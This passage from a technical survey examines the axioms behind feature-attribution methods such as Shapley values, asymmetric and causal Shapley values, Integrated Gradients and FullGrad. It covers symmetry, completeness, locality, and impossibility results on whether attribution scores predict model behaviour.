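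For models with only pairwise interactions, ESENSC equals the Shapley value and so satisfies linearity. For any model in which every feature is active, no score differs from its Shapley value by more than half the total size of the Möbius coefficients for groups of three to n − 1 features. In tests on California house prices and credit-bureau data, ESENSC stayed close to exact Shapley values and often beat sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP. However, those tests treat the Shapley value as the correct answer. Sampling methods can also get closer to it by evaluating more subsets, while ESENSC's error is fixed.

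## Symmetry: whether interchangeable features deserve equal credit

ESENSC drops linearity but gives interchangeable features equal scores. Other methods keep linearity, completeness and dummy, but drop symmetry.

### Two claims under one name

One symmetry claim is that a feature's score should not depend on its name or on the order of the columns in the data. The other, equal treatment, is that two features should get the same score if they add the same amount to every subset of the other features.

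If an attribution rule uses only the value function v, and its scores don't depend on how the features are named, then it must give interchangeable features equal scores. Swapping the names of two interchangeable features, x1 and x2, leaves v unchanged, so swapping their scores must also change nothing, which means the scores are equal. A rule that also uses other information can be independent of the names and still give interchangeable features different scores.

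Suppose a lender's database records in x1 whether an applicant's income is above some threshold, and a second database copies that entry into x2. Both entries give the same information about the model's output, so they are interchangeable under conditional expectations. Their scores clearly should not depend on the columns' names or order, but it is less obvious that the original and the copy deserve equal credit. Correcting an error in the original also corrects the copy, but correcting the copy does not correct the original. A rule that always adds the original first treats the two unequally without depending on their names.

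Whether features deserve equal credit also depends on whether they are interchangeable in the model or in the value function. Gevaert and Saeys call features symmetric in a model if reordering them never changes its output. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is x1 + x2 and the features are independent, each equal to 1 or 2. If x1 is 2 with probability 0.9 and x2 is 2 with probability 0.5, their scores at (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its average contributes more to the output's distance from its own average. That seems right, because the features have different averages even though they play the same role in the model.

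### Random-order values

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the features can be added. A random-order value allows any weights w(π) that are not negative and sum to 1:

φᵢ(v) = Σ_π w(π)·[v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where P is the set of features that come before i in the order π. In the running example, if the order with x1 first has weight w, the scores are 8 − 6w for x1 and 6w for x2. Setting w = ½ gives the Shapley value, 5 and 3.

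*Asymmetric Shapley values* states that these values uniquely satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy, but other values satisfy those three axioms too. For example, weighting the two orders by 2 and −1 satisfies them but gives scores of −4 and 12, even though x1 never lowers the output. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives the full version of Weber's theorem, which adds monotonicity, the requirement that no score be negative if adding features never lowers the output. Together, the four axioms single out the whole family of random-order values but don't determine the weights on the orders, which must be chosen some other way.

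*Asymmetric Shapley values* also says that only equal weights satisfy symmetry, and Il Idrissi and colleagues say that only equal weights give the Shapley value. Both statements are false when there are four or more features. For example, if the weights of four features' orders start out equal, doubling those of 1234 and 2143 and setting those of 1243 and 2134 to zero changes no score, because each feature still follows each set of features as often as before.

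### Giving credit to causes

Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige brought random-order values into machine learning to account for causes. Their *distal* weighting gives equal weight to all orders that place known causes before their effects, and zero to the rest. When it is used with conditional expectations, a cause gets credit for everything its value reveals about the output, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. The original income entry then gets all the credit and the copy gets none. The *proximate* weighting places effects before their causes. Neither weighting requires a complete causal graph.

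They tested the distal weighting on a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features and averaged the scores over the data. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equivalent to about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. The Shapley value had given much of that credit to features that sex helps predict, such as marital status and occupation.

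Their admissions example uses two simulated data sets. In both, 80% of women but only 20% of men apply to the more competitive department. In the first, admission depends only on department and test score, and the university admits 62% of men and 38% of women. In the second, an unrecorded referral also helps, and two thirds of men have one compared with one third of women. The rates are then 64% and 36%, so the rates alone hardly distinguish the two processes. (The formula printed in the appendix makes the women's usual department the easier one, which would reverse the first pair of rates. The labels are probably swapped.)

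Frye and colleagues trained a network on each data set, with gender, department and test score as inputs. When assigning credit, they added department before gender, so that gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. Gender's score was zero for the first network but not for the second. Its ordinary Shapley value was non-zero for both.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Asymmetric Shapley values* objected that placing department before gender reverses the order in the census example, where sex came first, and that readers could not tell which order to use. Placing gender first measures all of its influence, while placing department first leaves out the influence that passes through department choice. The axioms can't determine whether that influence is fair.

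The order in which features are added can also determine most of the result by itself. In a test on one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps, adding the steps in time order made the scores fall by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Each recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so no part of it is systematically more informative. Adding the steps backwards would presumably have moved the credit to the end.

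The distal weighting, which places causes first, favours causes when features carry the same information, but it favours effects when the model needs both features together. In the running example, adding x1 first gives scores of 2 and 6, so x2 gets the entire joint effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) shows the same thing with a network that computes XOR on two independent bits. When the output is 1, each bit has a Shapley value of ¼. If we declare that x1 precedes x2, the scores become 0 and ½, even if the causal link between them has zero strength.

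### Causes in the world and causes in the model

Another reviewer asked what happens if A causes B but the model has not learned this and treats the two alike. The asymmetric method can still give A the higher score, which may misdescribe the model. Janzing and colleagues would reject the causal order on this ground, since they set aside causes outside the model when they defend the random baseline.

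Heskes and colleagues think that causes in the world do matter, but that symmetry can stay. They put the causal knowledge into the value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Here "do" means setting the features in the world, which also changes whatever they cause. For example, setting the season changes the likely temperature, but not the other way around. Janzing and colleagues instead use "do" for setting a model's inputs.

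Suppose a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, adding 100 rentals for each degree. Two days are both 2 degrees below the yearly average, so both predictions are 200 rentals below average. One day is in winter, when temperatures are normally 10 degrees below the yearly average, and the other is in autumn, when they are normally 1 degree above. The table gives the scores for season first and temperature second.

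| Method | Winter day | Autumn day |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0, −200 | 0, −200 |
| Causal Shapley | −500, +300 | +50, −250 |
| Asymmetric, season first | −1,000, +800 | +100, −300 |

The random baseline correctly shows that the model ignores the season. The other two explain how the day got its prediction, including the season's effect on temperature. Heskes and colleagues found a similar contrast in real rental data for 10 October and 3 December 2012, both at about 13 °C. The random baseline explained the two predictions almost identically, although that temperature was low for October and high for December. Heskes and colleagues accept that the asymmetric version may suit events with a clear order in time, but they find the symmetric one much less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model.

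Causal orders have another problem when the features are effects of the target. Suppose a disease causes inflammation, which causes fever, and an ideal model predicts the disease from both. The distal weighting adds inflammation first, so fever scores zero if it provides no further information. Here the feature closest to the target is added first, but when the features form a causal chain leading to the target, the furthest one is added first and keeps its credit. *cc-Shapley* (2026) criticises asymmetric values for this inconsistency.

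### Duplicated features

Suppose the two income entries, x1 and x2, are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and both are 1 for the applicant. One model outputs x1 and does not use x2. Another outputs the average, (x1 + x2)/2. If we state the axioms for the model itself, the dummy axiom requires x2 to get a score of zero in the first model, and symmetry requires x1 and x2 to get equal scores in the second.

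| Method | Model reads only x1 | Model averages both |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| Conditional Shapley | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| Asymmetric, x1 first | ½, 0 | ½, 0 |
| Asymmetric, x2 first | 0, ½ | 0, ½ |
| Causal Shapley, x1 causes x2 | ½, 0 | ⅜, ⅛ |
| Causal Shapley, x2 causes x1 | ¼, ¼ | ⅛, ⅜ |

Only the random baseline meets both requirements. The conditional and asymmetric methods can't distinguish the two models, because the models agree on every real applicant. If x2 is the original entry, the asymmetric method gives it all the credit, even for the model that never reads it. That answer is useful to someone looking for the source of an error, but it misdescribes what the model reads.

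Duplicates also affect other features' scores. In the product of A and B, adding C, a copy of B, raised A's conditional score from ½ to ⅔. A raises the output only when it is added after B or C, which happens in half the orders without C and two-thirds of the orders with it.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* says that asymmetric values avoid this if C is known to be an effect of B, because C gets zero and A and B keep their old scores. Under the distal weighting, C does get zero, but A and B need not keep their old scores. The weighting allows the orders ABC, BAC and BCA, and A precedes B only in the first. With equal weights, A still gets ⅔, and B gets ⅓. To restore the old scores of ½ each, the weights must put A before B half the time.

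A 2026 method makes such weights possible. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, combine a required partial order with a positive weight λ for each feature. Let M_t be the set of features that could come last among the first t in an order without breaking the required order. Each permitted order π then has a probability proportional to

Π_t λ_{π_t}·|M_t| / Σ_{k∈M_t} λ_k,

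where π_t is the feature in position t. Equal weights make all permitted orders equally likely, and raising a feature's weight tends to move it later. If C's weight grows without limit while A's and B's stay equal, the order BCA disappears and the other two approach a probability of ½ each. The scores then approach ½ for A, ½ for B and 0 for C.

Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only distribution of a certain product form that makes the probabilities of choosing available features proportional to their weights and reduces to equal probabilities when the weights are equal. They recommend varying one weight at a time to find scores that depend heavily on it. This check is sensible because the theorem does not determine what the weights should be.

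Duplicate features remain a problem even with a single baseline. Suppose all features are 1 and the baseline is zero. The models A·(B + C)/2, A·B·C and A·max(B, C) give the same output whenever B and C are copies of the same 0/1 feature, but A's Baseline Shapley score is ½ in the first, ⅓ in the second and ⅔ in the third. A's score therefore depends on how the model combines two features that never differ in practice.

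Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a rule, proportional marginal effects, that also denies credit to an unused, correlated feature but doesn't require choosing an order. It divides the variance of a model's output in proportion to the features' contributions. For X1 + X2, with an unused X3 that has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, the Shapley shares are about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, while the proportional shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. However, proportional sharing violates linearity.

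### Products and powers

Swapping the features changes the model x1·x2², so a symmetry axiom stated for the model does not apply to it. Integrated Gradients gives x1 ⅓ of the credit and x2 ⅔, but a symmetry axiom stated for the value function requires the Shapley value's equal split.

Both methods treat interchangeable units equally, but they differ in whether they count a repeated factor as one unit or several. If the model is written as x1·x2·x2 and each factor is treated as a separate feature, the three factors form an AND gate and get ⅓ each, which gives x2 a total of ⅔. Counting factors this way always reproduces the Integrated Gradients split for a product of powers, including the 100-to-1 split for x1^100·x2.

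Symmetry also does not constrain the scores when a symmetric model receives unequal inputs, as with (x1 + x2)³ at (2, 1). Preferring the Integrated Gradients scores in that case depends on a separate axiom, proportionality.

### Where equal credit is still justified

The objections do not apply to the claim about names. Asymmetric methods also satisfy it, provided that each feature keeps its weight and its place in the causal order when it is renamed.

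Equal treatment is well supported for the narrower purpose of explaining how a model responds to changes in its inputs. If two inputs enter the model in the same way and have the same values and baselines, nothing about the model could justify favouring one of them. The axiom has much weaker support when the question is where the information in a prediction came from, because the value function does not record which feature caused which.

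For those questions, someone has to supply the causal order. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, takes a partial order from the user and, for causal Shapley values, also a specification of which groups of features share a hidden common cause. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies asymmetric values to genetic data and gives an example in which the genes must precede one of three other variables, which removes half of the 24 possible orders. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) covers how to compute asymmetric values efficiently and is motivated by the same concern that Shapley values may not separate a feature from one that it determines.

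Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal assumptions would cancel the benefits of their method. Users could not detect such a mistake from the scores, since these satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy whatever causal order the user supplies.

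## Completeness and locality: whether distant inputs may shape the explanation

Linearity and symmetry govern how a method divides credit among the features. Completeness sets the total credit to f(x) − f(x′), so the explanation depends on the model's output at the baseline x′ as well as at the input x. The baseline may be very unlike the input, as a black image is unlike a photograph of a dog, and the network may behave quite differently near the two. Completeness can therefore conflict with locality, which requires the explanation at an input to depend only on how the model behaves near that input.

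### Three meanings of "local"

Only one of the common meanings of "local" conflicts with completeness. Lundberg and Lee call a method local if it explains the output for a single input rather than the model's behaviour over a whole population. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness and are local in this sense, however distant the baseline.

The same paper's "local accuracy" is just completeness, so it constrains the explanation at the input and the baseline but not at the points around the input.

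The disputed axiom concerns the points surrounding the input. LIME, an older method, comes closer to satisfying it by fitting a linear model to the outputs for altered versions of the input, with more weight on versions closer to the original. But it measures closeness by how many simplified features are switched off, so replacing one large patch of an image counts as a small change. The weights that make LIME's regression produce the Shapley value ignore closeness, since they give a version with only one feature on as much weight as a version with only one feature off.

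### Functions that level off

The gradient is strictly local because it uses only the slope at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show its weakness with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x a score of 0, even though x is the only feature and the output has risen from 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem, called saturation, here by using the average slope between the baseline and the input. The slope is 1 along the first half of that path and 0 along the second, so the score is 2 · ½ = 1.

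Zero is still the right answer to a question about small changes. Suppose x is an applicant's income and the model stops adding points once x reaches 1. A slightly higher income would not help an applicant at 2, but the point that applicant already has came from income.

A definition of locality must also specify how far from the input still counts as local. For example, the average slope between 2 − r and 2 + r is 0 for any r up to 1, but it is 1/6 for r = 1.5 and 1/4 for r = 2. Sarpong and Commey count the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that studies should report.

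Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness is incompatible with a local version of dummy, which gives a feature a score of zero if the model's output does not depend on it within some fixed distance of the input. Their proof uses a step function, but the capped function also shows the conflict. At x = 2, with a distance of ½, local dummy requires a score of 0 and completeness requires 1.

Saturation also affects work on language models. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, study methods that search for a circuit, the small part of a network responsible for some behaviour, by scoring the connections between its components. A fast method multiplies the change in a connection's activation by a gradient. For one connection that they examined, the gradient was close to zero at the original activation and along the first and last fifths of the straight path to the replacement.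 They therefore let the path follow steep slopes instead, which improved the faithfulness of the circuits by up to 17.7% on individual tasks with GPT-2 models. (Faithfulness here means how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance.)

Their formula averages the gradient along the new path and multiplies that average by the full distance between the endpoints, so it no longer guarantees completeness. For the capped function, averaging only over the steep stretch from 0 to 1 and multiplying by the distance of 2 would give a score of 2, twice the actual change in output. This overestimate may not matter for ranking connections, but it would matter to someone who read the scores as amounts.

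Complete methods can miss a nearby change as well. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) discusses the function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero. With a baseline of (−1, −1), Integrated Gradients also assigns zero to both features, since the function is flat along the whole path. These attributions satisfy completeness because the output is 0 at both ends of the path, even though increasing both features to 2 would raise the output to 2.

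### The counting argument

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that the conflict goes beyond flat regions. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each one f(x) = w·x + b, with weights w and constant b. An explanation has *weak dependence* on the input if its scores depend only on the region's w and b, and so stay the same throughout the region. The gradient has this property because its scores are w.

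Their definition of completeness is looser than the usual one. It requires some fixed rule φ that recovers the output from the scores S(x) and the input, so that φ(S(x), x) = f(x), but the scores need not add up to any particular value. In the version with a baseline, the rule must recover f(x) − f(x′) from the two points and the scores at each. Ordinary completeness would fail wherever the output varies within a region, because scores that stay the same throughout the region have a constant sum.

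The looser version fails because there are too few scores:

1. With D features, a region's linear function has D weights and one constant, which makes D + 1 numbers. The explanation has only D.
2. Two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores.
3. Given the same scores and the same input, φ returns the same output for both functions.
4. Two different linear functions cannot agree throughout a region, so φ is wrong for at least one of them.

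The capped function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and the function 1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − x), which levels off later, both have a slope of 1 at the baseline and a slope of 0 at x = 2, but their outputs at x = 2 are 1 and 1.5. No rule can therefore recover the outputs from the slopes at these two points.

The second step of the proof also assumes that the scores vary continuously with w and b. Without this assumption, a single score could encode both a weight and a constant by interleaving their digits, φ could decode them, and the scores would meet both definitions. Continuity rules this out because no continuous map from D + 1 dimensions to D is one-to-one. The assumption excludes little of use, since nobody could read the interleaved scores anyway.

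Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. They set it to 0 everywhere else, which creates jumps that no ReLU network can have. A continuous function that matches it in both regions is

x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1).

With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for both versions:

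| Input | Slopes at the input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two rows counter-intuitive because the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at all of these inputs. But the continuous version is a sum of one-feature functions, so every method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity must give these scores. Raising x2 from 0 to 1.5 adds 3.5 to the output. The scores mislead only readers who interpret them as slopes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives conditions under which such readers may do no better than random guessing.

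### Adding the biases to the explanation

One way out is to explain the output with more than D numbers. In a ReLU network, multiplying the input and all the bias parameters by k multiplies the output by k. Differentiating with respect to k, at k = 1, gives

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b,

where b now stands for all the network's bias parameters. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input slopes and the bias terms together the full-gradient. Both parts are constant within a region, and together they recover the output exactly, without a baseline.

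For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the feature gets 0, the outer bias 1 and the inner bias 0. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this to making the feature's score depend on a baseline. But an applicant would learn little from these scores, because a bias is not part of the application. The division among the biases also depends on how the network is written. At x = 0.5, the two biases get 1 and −1, but the equivalent formula x − ReLU(x − 1) has only one bias, which gets 0.

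The counting argument suggests a shorter list, made up of the D slopes and the region's constant, f(x) − ∇ₓf · x, which together are enough to recover the output. For the capped function at x = 2, this constant is the whole output, so the shorter list is complete but explains none of the output.

For images, Srinivas and Fleuret condense the full-gradient into a map called FullGrad, with one number per pixel. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, the output of a VGG-16 image classifier changed least for FullGrad. FullGrad also did best in a test that removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the network. These results support FullGrad as a practical method, but not the claim that an explanation should satisfy both axioms, because FullGrad itself cannot satisfy both with only one number per pixel, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge.

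### Moving the baseline closer

The conflict also disappears if the baseline lies in the same linear region as the input. The constants then cancel, and f(x) − f(x′) = w·(x − x′), so the slopes alone are enough. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) use this in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* to argue that path methods can have weak dependence. In the example above, this approach gives scores in the ratio 3 to 1 at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4).

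However, the proof leaves out the factor x − x′, and the ratio holds only if both features are equally far from their baselines. At (1.5, 1.5) with a baseline of (1.4, 1.2), both scores are 0.3. Weak dependence holds for the slopes but not for the scores, which are the slopes multiplied by the distances.

A nearby baseline also reintroduces the saturation problem. For the capped function at x = 2, a baseline of 1.5 gives the feature a score of zero. Completeness still holds, but only because the function has the same output at both points.

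In practice, Yang and colleagues group training images by the network's outputs and draw baselines from the input's group. Images with similar outputs need not lie in the same linear region. Yang and colleagues also want some baseline pixels to differ a lot from the input's, to represent absent features. Their method is therefore a compromise between a near baseline and a far one. It outperformed other path methods on two ImageNet classifiers.

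### Removing the biases from the network

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, change the model instead by removing its biases. A ReLU network then satisfies f(αx) = α·f(x) for any α ≥ 0, so its gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients reduces to xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, which takes one gradient calculation and satisfies completeness.

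They retrained three image classifiers without biases, and top-5 accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. In the ordinary networks, the products of input and gradient differed from Integrated Gradients by 79% to 98% on average. Without biases, the difference was at most 1.2%, which they attributed to numerical error in the integral.

A network without biases cannot compute the capped function, because its output must keep growing in proportion to its input. For images this can be an advantage. Reducing the contrast scales all the class scores equally, so the ranking of the classes stays the same, and AlexNet without biases lost no accuracy when tested on reduced contrast. This scaling makes less sense for a credit model, where doubling every entry in an application should not have to double the score. Hesse and colleagues also warn that the output for an input of zeros is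 always zero, and recommend checking first whether a given model can do without its biases. The result does not cover networks with smooth activations such as GELU, which do not scale in this way.

### What completeness is good for

Completeness fixes the scale of the scores, which linearity, dummy and symmetry leave open. A score of 3 then means 3 units of the model's output, out of a known total. Completeness constrains only the sum, so a single score can exceed the total, as when the looping paths gave scores of −7 and 15 for a total of 8.

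Il Idrissi and colleagues consider completeness the one essential axiom because it connects the scores to the quantity under study. They think SHAP appeals to people mainly because it breaks a prediction into parts, and much less because of the particular average it uses. If the quantity were instead the variance of the model's output, for example, completeness would guarantee that the scores add up to that variance.

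That connection is loose because the total depends on the baseline. In the running example, the four value functions compared earlier give totals between 4 and 8. Taimeskhanov and Garreau, who reject completeness as too restrictive, prove that the baseline cannot be dropped. If the scores had to sum to f(x), a model that always outputs 5 would need scores that sum to 5, but the dummy axiom gives every feature a score of zero.

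The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) finds no strong argument for treating completeness as a "holy grail" and regards no axiom as absolutely necessary. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) objects more specifically that completeness seems to hinder approximation of the value function. It drops the axiom and chooses the scores and a constant term together to minimise the error over all subsets.

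A three-input AND gate shows how much this can help. If each feature scores ⅓ and the constant is 0, the squared errors over the eight subsets add up to 1.67. The best fit has scores of ¼ and a constant of −¼, which reduces the total to 0.5. Keeping the scores at ⅓ and changing only the constant, to its best value of −⅜, reduces it to 0.54. In this example, most of the extra error comes from requiring the approximation to be exact at the baseline, and very little from requiring the scores to sum to the right total.

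### Why importance should sum to anything

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) question completeness itself. They study how important a feature is across a population, where the total is the variance the features explain. They see no reason why importance should be additive when features interact.

Suppose the outcome is X1·X2, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If either feature is missing, the best prediction is always 0 and the squared error rises by 1. LOCO (Leave Out COvariates) scores a feature by this rise in error, so it gives each feature 1, although the total variance is only 1. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, which is neither the variance the feature explains on its own (0) nor the rise in error when it is removed (1). Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer LOCO partly because its scores have a direct meaning, and they ask what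 a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean.

This objection also applies to single predictions, where removal scores count a joint effect more than once for the same reason. The second objection, about correlation, applies to single predictions only if the value function depends on correlations in the data.

In their main example of correlation, all d features are always equal. If only X1 appears in the formula for the outcome, with coefficient β, LOCO gives it 0 and the Shapley value gives it β²/d, which is close to zero when there are many features. If every feature except X1 appears, each with coefficient γ, the Shapley value of X1 can be large. They print it as γ²d², which is a mistake. Completeness requires the Shapley values to sum to the explained variance, γ²(d − 1)², and the d identical features share this equally, so X1 gets γ²(d − 1)²/d. With ten features and γ = 1, that is 8.1 instead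 of 100. Their criticism of completeness still stands, since X1 gets credit without appearing in the formula, but the axiom's use in finding this mistake counts in its favour.

In place of Shapley's axioms, they propose three others:

- *Functional dependence*: a feature's importance is zero exactly when the expected outcome, given all the features, does not depend on it.
- *Correlation-free*: importance does not depend on how the feature is related to the other features.
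- *Linear agreement*: if the expected outcome is Σⱼ βⱼ·xⱼ, feature j has importance βⱼ².

Completeness does not hold under these axioms. For 2·X1 + 3·X2, the importances are 4 and 9 regardless of the features' variances. If the features are independent and each has a variance of 4, the explained variance is 52, but the importances sum to 13.

Verdinelli and Wasserman construct a measure that satisfies all three axioms by asking what LOCO would be if the feature were independent of the others. They call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because the new measure is harder to estimate. It needs predictions for feature combinations that rarely occur in the data, and the main objection to the random baseline is that it needs them too. They instead recommend a rescaled LOCO that satisfies linear agreement but is not correlation-free in general.

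Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, repeat the objection to completeness but doubt that importance should always be correlation-free. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area give overlapping information about its price. Someone who wants to know what each adds may want to discount the overlap, but someone who only wants good predictors may not.

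One proposal uses a single minimal axiom, that a feature has zero importance exactly when it provides no information about the outcome beyond that in the other features. The Shapley value violates this axiom when it credits an unused feature that is correlated with a used one.

The minimal axiom is sometimes compatible with completeness. Proportional marginal effects, the rule that gave an unused, correlated feature zero, divide the whole variance. But the two axioms conflict when features are exact copies. Neither copy adds anything to the other, so both get zero, even if together they determine the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest removing duplicates beforehand or keeping one representative of each group.

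## Whether methods that satisfy the axioms predict the model's behaviour

A lender might tell an applicant that income added 3 points to their score. The applicant may then want to know how the score would change if their income rose a little, but none of the axioms guarantees that the explanation will help them predict this. An explanation is faithful in the predictive sense if it helps its reader answer such questions.

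*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2024) proves that methods that are complete and linear are not guaranteed to predict the model's behaviour. In the worst case, predictions based on their scores are no better than random guesses.

### Three models with the same score

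One feature is enough to see the problem. Take the input x = 1 and the baseline 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (constant) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| min(1 + x, 2 − x) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first model equals x near the input, so its output is rising there. The second is flat and the third is falling. Completeness requires the only feature's attribution to equal the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, which is zero in every row. Knowing those two outputs doesn't help distinguish the models either, since all three agree at both points.

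A non-zero score is no more reliable. The model min(2 − x, 11x − 4) rises from −4 at the baseline to 1 at the input x = 1, so x gets a score of 5. But the output is falling at that input, so an applicant who raised x because its score was positive would lower the output.

### The general theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an explanation as someone who runs a statistical test. The reader has to choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that a small increase in feature i does not raise the output (the null hypothesis, H₀) or that it does (the alternative, H₁). A test h takes the list of scores and returns the probability that the reader chooses H₁. Two numbers measure how good the test is:

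- *Specificity* is the lowest probability of correctly choosing H₀, over all models for which H₀ is true: min 1 − h(A(x, x′, f)).
- *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of correctly choosing H₁, over all models for which H₁ is true: min h(A(x, x′, f)).

A perfect test has 1 for both. A reader who ignores the scores and chooses H₁ with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which sum to 1. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear method can do better:

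specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The result needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input that the hypotheses are about, or, if the method averages over several baselines, some of them must. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any simple behaviour inside the neighbourhood with freely chosen behaviour outside it. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces and neural networks of moderate size can both do this.

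The proof extends the one-feature example:

1. Choose one local behaviour that fits H₀ and one that fits H₁, each a sum of one-feature functions. Near the input, the two models could be −x1 + x2 and x1 + x2.
2. Choose any list of target scores a₁, …, aₙ.
3. Outside the neighbourhood, bend each one-feature function until its value at the input exceeds its value at the baseline by exactly aᵢ. The assumptions ensure that there is room to do this and that the resulting models belong to the class.
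4. Completeness and linearity now give feature i the score aᵢ in both models.
5. The test receives the same list for both models, so it returns the same probability p. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

The proof uses linearity only for sums of one-feature functions, so it covers every method that satisfies completeness, dummy and full linearity, including Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley and the asymmetric Shapley values with a fixed baseline. It does not use symmetry, so requiring symmetry to single out one method from this family does not make that method's scores more predictive. The proof may not apply to conditional Shapley values when features are correlated, because they give one feature credit for a function of another feature.

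The theorem shows that a reader can infer little from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but completeness and linearity are compatible.

If either assumption is dropped, the scores can be informative. For a linear model, the reader can recover the slope in feature i exactly by dividing that feature's score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A baseline inside the neighbourhood also helps, since the scores must then add up to a local change in output. A distant baseline is enough if the reader has scores for two nearby inputs. For max(x, 1 − x), the score is 0 at x = 1 and 0.1 at x = 1.1, and the difference between them is the change in output, which the reader could get more directly by evaluating the model at both inputs.

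### Tests on trained networks

The models in the proof are constructed to make attributions misleading, and Bilodeau and colleagues concede that training may give real networks enough structure to make attributions useful. They therefore also ran tests on eight datasets, with two practical tasks. In algorithmic recourse, a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better outcome. In the search for spurious features, a developer checks whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray.

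The paper reports its results as ROC curves, which show the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity as the threshold for a high score changes. Random guessing produces a diagonal line. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often stayed close to that line, so training had not reliably supplied the missing structure. The paper gives no summary number for each curve, so it is hard to say how far apart the methods were.

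Their alternative is to define the task and then query the model directly. A lender can run the model on incomes of 1 and 1.1 to see whether the higher income gets a higher score. To find out whether any change within some range would reverse a refusal, the lender can try many random changes in that range. If 5% of the possible changes would reverse it, 60 random trials have a more than 95% chance of finding at least one. In the paper's tests, repeatedly evaluating the model this way could outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

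Querying the model directly does not obviously take more computation than Integrated Gradients or the Shapley value, which also need many evaluations of the model, most of them far from the input. But each query answers only the question someone thought to ask, and people often turn to an attribution because they don't yet know what to ask.

### Local methods have a similar limit

The gradient does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not cover it, but it does give the correct slope at the input. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much a reader can learn from the gradient about the model's outputs at other inputs.

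One way to define an informative explanation is to compare two sets of models. The first contains every model in a given class that produces the observed output at the input, and the second contains only those that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set has a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best-fitting model in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1. An explanation can therefore rule out some models without being informative. Among decision trees of depth three, for example, a gradient of zero rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at the input, and the remaining trees can fit random labels just as well as the full set.

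For linear models, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the gradient and the output together leave only one possible model, and the complexity drops to zero. For the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative at all, because a function's slope at one point can change without changing its outputs at any other sampled point. For example, x + 0.01·sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope at 0 is 101 instead of 1.

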